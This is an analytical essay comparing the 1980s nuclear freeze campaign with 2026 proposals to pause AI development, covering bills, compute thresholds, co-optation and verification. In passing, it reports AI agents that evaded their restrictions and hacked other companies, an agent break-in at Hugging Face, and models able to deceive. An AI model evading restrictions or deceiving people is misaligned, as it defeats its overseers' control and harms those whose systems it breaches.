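Forsberg's side replied that a complete halt is easier to write down and to police than a partial one. Under a partial agreement, an inspector who sees a missile leave a factory has to work out whether it is a permitted type, whereas any new missile is a possible violation of a complete halt. In her *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg treated completeness as necessary for this reason.

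The reply works fairly well for plutonium plants and large missiles. It works badly for fighter aircraft and cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or non-nuclear weapons and which both countries wanted to keep building. Supporters suggested allowing only non-nuclear versions, replacing old aircraft one for one, or leaving aircraft out and controlling the warheads instead. The number of proposals suggests that none of them fully satisfied supporters. This difficulty was minor for the nuclear freeze, but it is the main one for an AI freeze, because the same general-purpose model can write a school lesson or break into a computer network.

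### What the AI campaigns ask for

The AI demands differ considerably. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarizes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, quotes the key passages of the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders's later bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so it has two rows below.

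| Demand | What stops | Threshold | Who is bound | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, 1980 | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | None; like-for-like replacement allowed | The United States and the Soviet Union | Indefinitely | Nothing; reductions follow |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | The calendar |
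| PauseAI's treaty | Training | The most powerful general AI systems | All countries | Until its condition is met | Knowing how to build such systems safely and under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development | Superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | Until both conditions are met | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Data center moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centers | None based on models | Builders in the United States | Unspecified | A new law that expressly ends it |
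| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Development and deployment | Superintelligence or its "precursor characteristics" | Anyone in the United States | Permanently | Only repeal |
| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations in training | Developers in the United States | Until its condition is met | A new federal department, fully staffed and with rules in place |
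| Irreplaceable, October 2026 | "AI" | None in the slogan | AI companies | Not stated in the slogan | Not stated in the slogan |

Forsberg never had to say what would end her freeze, because frozen arsenals would still deter attack and the next step was to shrink them. Most AI campaigners expect to allow more powerful systems eventually, so they need a way to decide when. A six-month pause is easy to understand, but it would have expired regardless of what anyone had learned. The Statement's conditions are more sensible, although it isn't clear who would certify a "broad scientific consensus," or whether one is possible among researchers who disagree this much.

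Sanders and Casar chose an administrative condition for ending their pause. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. This is the most concrete of the conditions, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the department. A president could end the pause early by staffing the department quickly and writing lax rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

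The bill also departs from Forsberg's advice about acting together. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised a domestic ban and pause along with efforts to reach international agreements, but the pause would not wait for those agreements. Casar said some people inside and outside the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said earlier in 2026 that they would support pausing or slowing down if others did too, according to the same office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

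The sponsors' pause would be mutual among American companies, so none would have to fear losing ground to a domestic competitor. The freeze campaign also found a way to start with domestic legislation. In December 1983 it began asking Congress to suspend funds for tests and new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. An AI bill could include a similar condition about China.

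### What exactly is frozen?

The nuclear arsenals of 1982 consisted of warheads, missiles and bombers, which inspectors could at least in principle count. Missing a few hardly mattered, because a hundred secret warheads add little to 20,000. One secret AI model could matter much more, since a company can run thousands of copies of it.

AI capability also depends on more than hardware. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. A limit on training operations restricts only the first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that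 advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier American bill that defines advanced AI as systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sanders and Casar's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. That would cover GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about twice as many.

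A low threshold helps for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab could train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations at the start of a pause with just under the limit of 10²⁵ about 15 months later. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, and the 2025 bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition. But to keep up, they would have to lower it more than 200-fold over three years, to about 5 × 10²² operations. OpenAI used more than that to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rules would by then apply to many universities and small companies.

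Progress would probably fall below that rate during a pause, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, often large ones. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nobody knows how much a ban on large training runs would slow the discovery of better algorithms. A limit on computing power alone would therefore most likely slow AI progress, possibly substantially, but not freeze it.

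Forsberg faced a version of this problem, because counting warheads does not reveal how accurate the missiles are. She proposed a ban on missile tests, because nobody would rely on a new missile that had never flown. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on experiments that lead to better training methods. Missile tests are hard to hide, but a useful experiment on a small model may need only a few researchers and some rented chips.

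Her distinction between maintenance and improvement would also be hard to apply to AI. Replacing a missile's worn-out guidance computer with an identical one does not make the missile more dangerous. But retraining a model to refuse more requests for help with weapons may also make it better at other things, and it would be perverse for a safety law to forbid such retraining.

The other option is to define the limit by what a system can do, as Sanders and Casar do in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their first definition, published on September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. General-purpose models already on sale arguably met this description, because a broad range need not include very many tasks. According to Stan, the version introduced on September 23 covers only systems that beat human performance in most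 domains or tasks, or that are able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

That is an improvement, but the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to Roll Call. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection has some force, because the senator's September 3 release describes agents that evaded their restrictions and hacked into other companies, which is hard to do without some ability to deceive. If the ban covers existing models, it is closer to a recall than a freeze, and voters who like ChatGPT may not have realized that they were being asked to support a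 recall.

Developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so under a capability limit they could break a ban on development before anyone had tested the model. It may be best to require advance permission for projects above a limit on operations, and to use capability tests to decide which systems a company may keep or release. The bill goes some way toward this by requiring companies, after the pause, to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. But inspectors would still need access to the labs, which much of the nuclear freeze would not have required.

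### A simple slogan or a precise rule

Vagueness helped the nuclear freeze campaign a lot. Kehler remembers reporters complaining that they couldn't find local people to argue against the freeze. The National Academies describe several kinds of supporter with different aims, including some who doubted that a freeze was workable but thought it was a good way to push Reagan back into negotiations. They could all support a "freeze" because nobody made them agree on specifics such as cruise missiles.

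The freeze campaign lost supporters in Congress when it made its demand more specific. Some members had supported the general resolution of 1983 and also voted for the MX missile. They could no longer do both after the campaign decided that December to press for a halt in funding for particular tests and weapons. Arguably, the support it lost had never meant much. Still, a movement that measures its strength by how many people endorse its slogan should expect to lose some of them when it proposes a bill.

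This seems to be happening with AI already. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, responded to Sanders's plan the day the senator announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) was comfortable with Sanders's post calling for an immediate global pause, and thought a temporary pause of some years might be necessary. But he opposed the plan itself because it included a permanent, unilateral ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their bill.

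But details can also attract people whom a slogan would not. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and people in their position may reasonably want to know what they are endorsing. Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", is broad enough for nurses, climate activists and people worried about extinction to chant together, but each may have a different halt in mind. A nurse who wants hospitals to stop using AI, for example, would not get that from a limit on training new models.

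"Freeze AI" doesn't specify which activities would stop, whereas Forsberg's slogan, though vague about details, at least listed "testing, production and deployment." Campaigners could easily make the demand clearer by adding a few words, such as "no more powerful models until they are safe," but they would then have to decide whether they all want that.

### The case against pausing at all

Some critics would oppose even a well-drafted pause. President Trump argues that whoever reaches superintelligence first "wins," so stopping would let China win. Other objections would apply even if every country paused.

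One objection to a pause is that progress would only accumulate until it ended. If labs are barred from training large models but keep finding better methods, the first models after the pause could be a bigger jump than any so far, with less time for anyone to adapt. Labs would restart after a six-month pause with methods about two and a half times as efficient, if efficiency kept growing sixfold a year. This is a good argument against a short pause that covers only large training runs. It is weaker against a long pause that ends gradually, or one combined with limits on new data centers, since labs would then have fewer chips to use when the pause ended.

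Another objection closely resembles the one about safer missiles. Researchers learn how advanced AI goes wrong by studying it, and the next model might be easier to control than the current one, so a pause on training could hold back safety work. But researchers would still have the existing models, and these seem to misbehave often enough to provide problems to study for some time, which weakens the objection.

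A pause would also have downsides, and Casar himself expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs from AI. He stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so many specialized medical models could continue, but some discoveries would probably come later. If a pause delayed the cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year by two years, a million more people would die, which would be a terrible loss. But if the same pause lowered the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million people in expectation, not counting future generations.

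These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about whether a pause would reduce the risk. Anyone who thinks it would, even slightly, should be willing to accept quite large delays. Others expect a pause to increase the risk because they think it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards or leave less careful developers in front. For them, the lost cures are an additional reason to oppose it.

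## What happens when governments and companies adopt part of a demand

Officials who think a demand is unwise still have to answer the people making it, so they often adopt part of the demand or just its language. This is called co-optation, and it can advance a movement's aim, reduce the pressure behind it, or do some of both. On March 10, 1982, Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced the nuclear freeze resolution in the Senate. The next day, the Washington Post ran a column headlined "Reagan Should Co-opt Nuclear Protest" (cited in Santese 2023, *The SDI*).

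### How co-optation works

Co-optation works because some of a movement's supporters will settle for less than others. When pressure rises enough that those in power feel they have to respond, they look for a version of the demand that is easier for them to accept. Supporters who joined because they were frightened and never cared much about the details are satisfied and stop campaigning. The remaining activists have fewer supporters and find it harder to win the rest of the demand.

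Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 people who marched against nuclear tests in 1961 were mainly worried about fallout in milk. A treaty that ends the fallout would leave 30 to campaign against the remaining tests. Attendance would fall by the same amount whether the president sincerely believed in the compromise or only wanted the protests to die down.

Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a concession is worth having. Advocates can more easily check whether anyone can enforce it and whether the disputed activity declines afterwards, by counting tests, missiles or training runs. A concession can also make the next demand easier to win by creating inspectors, reporting duties or an annual budget vote. It can make the next demand harder to win if, for example, the government wins support for the compromise by promising to expand whatever the compromise leaves out.

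### The test ban of 1963

Something like this happened with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty was binding, and it ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. (France and China stayed out, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.)

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not reduce the number of American tests. By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States conducted 183 nuclear tests from 1958 to 1962, or about 37 a year, even though neither superpower tested for nearly three of those years. From 1964 to 1968 it conducted 229, or about 46 a year, all of them underground. The Soviet Union, which had little experience of underground testing, conducted 172 tests in the first period and 75 in the second. The two countries conducted roughly two thirds of all their tests after the treaty.

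Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984), he settled for a partial ban because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed a complete one, and he believed he could not get it through the Senate without their support. Disagreement with the Soviets over inspections was another obstacle. The Chiefs wanted something in return even for the partial ban, so Kennedy promised them an extensive program of underground tests.

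Miller regards concessions made to win support for an agreement as a normal part of arms control. When Richard Nixon sought support for SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement, his defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their backing fairly explicitly conditional on a broad program of new strategic weapons.

The test-ban movement shrank quickly. The historian Paul Boyer described the years from 1963 to 1980 as a passage "from activism to apathy." He cited polls in which the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by the mid-1960s. SANE and Women Strike for Peace survived, but they turned increasingly to the Vietnam War.

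The treaty was only partly responsible for the decline in activism. Relations with the Soviet Union had also improved, and the Vietnam War gave activists something more urgent to oppose. But underground tests put very little radioactive fallout in people's milk, so once the treaty moved testing underground, most people lost their main reason to notice it.

Those who still wanted a complete ban waited until 1992 for the United States to stop testing nuclear weapons, and the Senate rejected a comprehensive treaty in 1999. Still, refusing the compromise seems unlikely to have helped, because the Chiefs and the Senate would probably have opposed a complete ban just as strongly in 1964. The treaty was worth having for its public health benefits alone, though Miller thinks it did little to restrain the arms race.

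### The freeze in the House and Senate

Opponents of the freeze resolution kept the word "freeze" but changed what it meant. Reagan endorsed a rival resolution that called for a freeze only after the two sides had cut their forces to equal levels, which would have let new American weapons go ahead in the meantime. On August 5, 1982, the House rejected the original freeze by 204 votes to 202 and passed a substitute similar to the resolution Reagan had endorsed.

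The House, now with more Democrats, took up the freeze resolution again in 1983. According to the National Academies, opponents tried to delay it and to add so many amendments that it could no longer be called simple. The version that passed on May 4, by 278 votes to 149, would have ended the freeze if the two countries failed to achieve reductions within a set period. It also made the freeze an objective of START, the president's arms talks, so officials who opposed a freeze would have been in charge of pursuing one.

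The resolution gained 76 votes in nine months. Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the November 1982 elections. Even if that was correct and all the new members voted yes, at least 46 of the additional votes came from elsewhere, and the amendments probably attracted many of them. Both sides claimed victory afterwards.

Even the original text was only a statement of opinion and would not have been binding. In October 1983 the Senate set a freeze amendment aside by 58 votes to 40. Senators who had voted against it could then support a "build-down," under which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one. By then the administration had included a version of the build-down in its position at the START arms talks, and the sponsors withdrew their amendment. Meanwhile Congress kept funding most of the new weapons, including the B-1 bomber and the Trident II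 missile.

Congress did more in a much less famous vote in December 1982, when it refused to pay for the first five MX missiles until the administration produced an adequate plan for where to put them. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the freeze movement with this defeat and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation.

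The gain was limited because the vote did not cancel the program. The administration proposed a new plan in April 1983, and in May, three weeks after the freeze resolution passed, the House agreed to release money for the missile. But the earlier vote was binding, and it showed that Congress could hold back the MX. Opponents could then try again in each year's budget, and they eventually helped limit the force to 50 missiles.

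### Arms talks and missile defense

The White House's response to the freeze campaign is an unusually well-documented case of co-optation. In the spring of 1982, the White House set up the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, a group of officials from several departments. Santese, who has read the group's papers, says it wanted to keep worried people from becoming antinuclear activists. Its members hoped to persuade them that the president's policies were the best way to "do something" about the danger of nuclear war.

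On May 9, 1982, Reagan announced his START proposal in a speech at Eureka College. Knopf counts the early start of these talks as an achievement of the freeze campaign, while Santese treats the announcement as part of the effort to defeat the campaign. Both are probably right. The campaign got negotiations started sooner, which also gave Reagan an answer to critics who said he wasn't negotiating.

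Missile defense was a stranger response, since nobody in the movement had asked for it. On March 23, 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the new freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to build a shield against Soviet missiles. He had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" two weeks earlier. In announcing the program, he spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and of eventually eliminating them, which sounded more ambitious than the campaign's goal of a freeze.

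Activists thought "Star Wars," as the press called the program, would start an arms race in space, but they struggled to organize against it because it was only research. With a missile, they could protest the factory, the price and the planned location. The freeze campaign added a few paragraphs about the program to its fact sheets and held no public events devoted to it that year.

Santese concludes that the missile defense program and Reagan's gentler tone eroded support for the movement, at least moderately. As evidence, she points out that Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about missile defense instead. Reagan also beat Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, by 59 percent to 41 two months later. The documents are convincing about what the White House wanted, but this evidence that it succeeded is fairly weak. The economy was growing strongly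 in 1984, and pollsters drop questions for many reasons. The House also passed the freeze resolution six weeks after the speech.

Some gestures also had consequences their designers had not intended. The START talks eventually led to a 1991 treaty that deeply cut both sides' long-range weapons. In Europe, as Wittner recounts in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, officials took the "zero option" from protesters' banners and expected Moscow to refuse it, but Gorbachev accepted it a few years later. A government that adopts a demand for show may find it awkward to back out if the other side accepts.

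### AI laws and pledges

So far, governments and AI companies have adopted measures that resemble the 1983 resolution more than the 1963 treaty, although some are binding. The table lists the main measures. The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Measure | Binding? | Main requirements | Limit on training |
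|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
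| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Outside evaluation "where appropriate"; sharing of information about serious incidents; means of shutting models down | None |
| Anthropic's own measures, autumn 2026 | No | Outside evaluators inside the company; a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A delay of at least six weeks to one model |

Two of the state laws were weakened somewhat as the freeze was in the House. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such ban. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal and a 90 percent cut in the maximum fine for a first violation before the law took effect.

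The remaining provisions mostly require companies to tell the public and the state what is going on. That is more than the freeze resolution achieved, because companies can't ignore these requirements. The disclosures could also help with later rules, because a legislature that wants to limit dangerous training will need to know who is doing it and what has gone wrong.

The danger for campaigners is that Congress might pass a similar law and stop states from going further. A weak federal law of this kind would fail to produce a pause and would also block the legislatures that have been most willing to act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Whether a bill overrides state law is probably the first thing a campaigner should check.

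The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is not binding. Six governments and ten companies signed it at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

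The developers among the signatories promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training, and the declaration gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. But the signatories did not agree on a level of risk that would require developers to use these mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

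### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei has come closest to adopting the campaigners' language. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers supported the call and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

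He added that "pacing" does not mean halting training. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Now they have plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The 2023 letter asked for only six months.

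In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but he also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay, from November to January, was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

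Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the measures' effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group's model suggests that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

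These are median estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest why Amodei and his critics see the same six weeks so differently. Amodei is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic, whereas Lifland is estimating how much it slows the technology, and a delay can harm a company without slowing the technology much. Even if the true slowdown were ten times Lifland's estimate, it would provide about a month of the year or two that Amodei himself considers valuable.

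### Steps toward a pause, or a replacement for one

The main reason to treat these measures as steps toward a pause is that they could help verify one. A pause would last only if companies could check that their rivals were keeping to it, and Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Evaluators who can confirm that a lab has waited 14 days could later confirm that it has stopped. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, supports the evaluators and sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block frontier training that poses an unacceptable risk. A government with that power could order something close to a pause.

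Critics can reply that Kennedy wanted a complete ban and failed to get it, while Amodei has said publicly that he rejects a halt in principle unless he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A company in first place could sincerely favor a slower race and also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

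Lifland also objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, legislators who believe that evaluators and waiting periods have solved the problem could do real harm. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei suggests, a series of modest delays backed by law might be nearly enough. The two sides disagree about tactics partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

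There is little sign so far that the concessions have reduced protest. PauseAI's rally in London on November 21, its largest yet, came ten weeks after Amodei's first essay, and Irreplaceable quoted him to recruit people for its October walkout. Coxon's resignation in September also encouraged protest, so these events do not prove that Amodei's support helped. Still, it is easier to call for a slowdown when the head of a leading lab has called for one too.

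If the test ban is any guide, the concessions most likely to end protests are those that remove a harm people notice in their own lives. Few people have joined an AI protest because a lab had not published its safety framework, so a law requiring frameworks will not lead many of them to stop protesting. A law that shielded households from the cost of data centers, or kept chatbots away from children, might satisfy many more. Such laws could well be worth passing, but labs could obey them fully and keep training more powerful models.

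## The rival abroad: the Soviet Union then, China now

A law that stopped American labs from training more powerful models would leave Chinese labs free to carry on. Critics of the nuclear freeze made the same complaint about the Soviet Union. The freeze campaign answered that both countries would stop, and each would be able to check that the other had. Most voters liked this answer, but the Reagan administration did not, partly because it doubted that anyone could check on the Soviets and partly because it wanted to keep testing weapons anyway.

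### Support with a condition attached

An AP/NBC poll of April 1982, cited by the National Academies, found that 74 percent of Americans supported a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 percent opposed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a New York Times/CBS poll from that spring in which 72 percent supported a freeze at current levels, but only 30 percent would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

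So more than half of the freeze's supporters, about 42 of the 72, would apparently have dropped out if they had believed Reagan's claim that the Soviets were ahead. Forsberg had designed her demand to keep voters out of arguments about missile counts, but much of their support still depended on what they believed about those counts.

The condition also attracted people who would have rejected a one-sided demand. In 1983 Gallup polled evangelicals for the National Association of Evangelicals. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported that most approved of Reagan's nuclear arms policies but would also support a freeze under the right conditions. Between a quarter and a third had no opinion on several key questions, about ten points more than in the general public, so some of this support was probably weak.

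A poll about an AI pause that leaves out China is comparable only to the 72 percent result. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, came closer to the harder question in 2024, when it asked Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the word "careful" makes that option sound better, and the institute did not ask them to accept a Chinese lead. Support would probably be much lower if the question were as blunt as the one from 1982.

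### What the United States could see

The three things Forsberg wanted to stop were not equally easy to verify. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) judged deployment the easiest because putting missiles into the field involves a lot of activity that satellites can photograph. The SALT agreements had limited launchers rather than warheads for this reason.

Flight tests were also hard to hide. American satellites detected the heat of a rocket launch, and radars in Alaska and on a ship in the Pacific tracked the warheads as they came down. A new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), so a cheat would have had to escape notice many times. Laboratory tests of separate components were much harder to detect, but much less useful.

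Seismic stations could detect underground nuclear explosions, except perhaps very small ones. A country might muffle a small blast by setting it off in a large cavity, or try to hide it in the tremors of an earthquake. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms," since no technology can rule out the smallest ones. This is true, but few agreements of any kind could meet that standard.

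Production was the hardest part to verify. In 1981 American intelligence officials told Congress they had identified 134 major Soviet final assembly plants for weapons of all kinds and more than 3,500 supporting installations. The Federation of American Scientists argued that satellites could therefore confirm that the missile plants had closed. But watching known factories does not reveal an unknown one, and a warhead assembly workshop can be fairly small. The administration said that even very intrusive inspections would leave it with little confidence about warheads, and some specialists who had supported SALT shared the concern.

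The federation's solution was to gain time. It thought the Soviets would need at least two or three years to replicate their warhead plants in secret, and that the two governments could use those years to negotiate international safeguards on all nuclear material. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, and inspectors had already monitored them in other countries.

The Heritage Foundation pointed out that a satellite could not tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or a dozen, or whether new software had made it more accurate. Inspectors later solved a version of the warhead problem. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).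 Heritage was right about satellites but too pessimistic about what the Soviets would eventually let inspectors do, although nobody found a comparable way to check the software.

The two sides also disagreed about how much certainty was enough. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, observed that American analysts described anything below a 50 percent chance of detection as "low confidence," whereas a Soviet planner would probably consider cheating too risky to attempt even if the chance were slightly lower. The risk also accumulates. A secret program with a 30 percent chance of discovery each year would have about an 83 percent chance of discovery within five years.

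### The Soviet testing moratorium

The Soviet Union gave the United States a chance to try mutual restraint in 1985, after an American research group suggested it. The group, the Center for Defense Information in Washington, had written to Reagan in 1984 about a worldwide test ban. The State Department rejected the idea on December 31, saying that it doubted anyone could verify a ban and that testing helped keep the American deterrent credible. Less than three weeks later, the center proposed a moratorium to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

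Chernenko died in March, and that summer his successor, Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January 1 and could continue if the United States joined it (The Press, *Moscow calls again for test pause*, 1985).

Reagan refused, saying the United States needed tests of a kind the Soviets had already carried out. He instead invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada with whatever instruments they wanted, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985). No experts came, but in December Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating, provided the United States stopped testing too. Time noted that the Soviets had refused such access for 25 years.

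If verification was the main American objection, this should have weakened it. But in a March 1986 statement, also in the Reagan Library (1986), the White House said that the country needed "a moderate level of nuclear testing" for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, an objection that inspections could not resolve. It added that moratoria had disappointed the United States before, presumably referring to 1961, when the Soviet Union abandoned an earlier halt with a huge series of explosions. When Gorbachev extended his moratorium again in August 1986, American officials cited verification but also wanted tests for Reagan's missile defense program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

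The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months without a test. The United States had conducted more than 20 tests in that time.

Some American scientists had meanwhile tried to answer the verification argument. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. By mid-July a team from California had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, at what the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. Americans and Soviets ran the stations together,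 and in September 1987 they set off three chemical explosions to test the instruments' sensitivity.

An incident on August 1, 1986, showed both the value and the limits of such monitoring. The ground shook near Novaya Zemlya, another Soviet test site, in an area with few earthquakes. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that data from the region could not establish whether the Soviets had broken their moratorium, but that recordings from more distant stations eventually showed that it was an earthquake. A treaty needs some procedure for handling a suspected violation while the evidence is still unclear.

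van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring because they wanted testing to continue. Christopher Paine was hardly neutral, since he had helped to draft the Federation of American Scientists' model freeze. Still, the White House's own statement supports him to some extent. Better verification helps with officials who would accept a halt if they could trust it, but it does little to move officials who want to continue.

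### Whether protest only presses democracies

Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, argues that a disarmament movement that demands restraint from both sides will mostly get it from the democratic one, because elected leaders have to listen to protesters and dictators don't. In 1982, Reagan's officials similarly worried that freeze resolutions would show Moscow what Congress was likely to accept, and pointed out that nobody could put comparable pressure on the Soviet government.

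Ford describes covert Soviet support for Western peace groups and counts Carter's cancellation of the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, among its successes. He says Moscow tried to run the movement, but he does not think it did. At a press conference in November 1982, Reagan said the Soviets saw an advantage in a freeze movement "since they are out ahead" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*).

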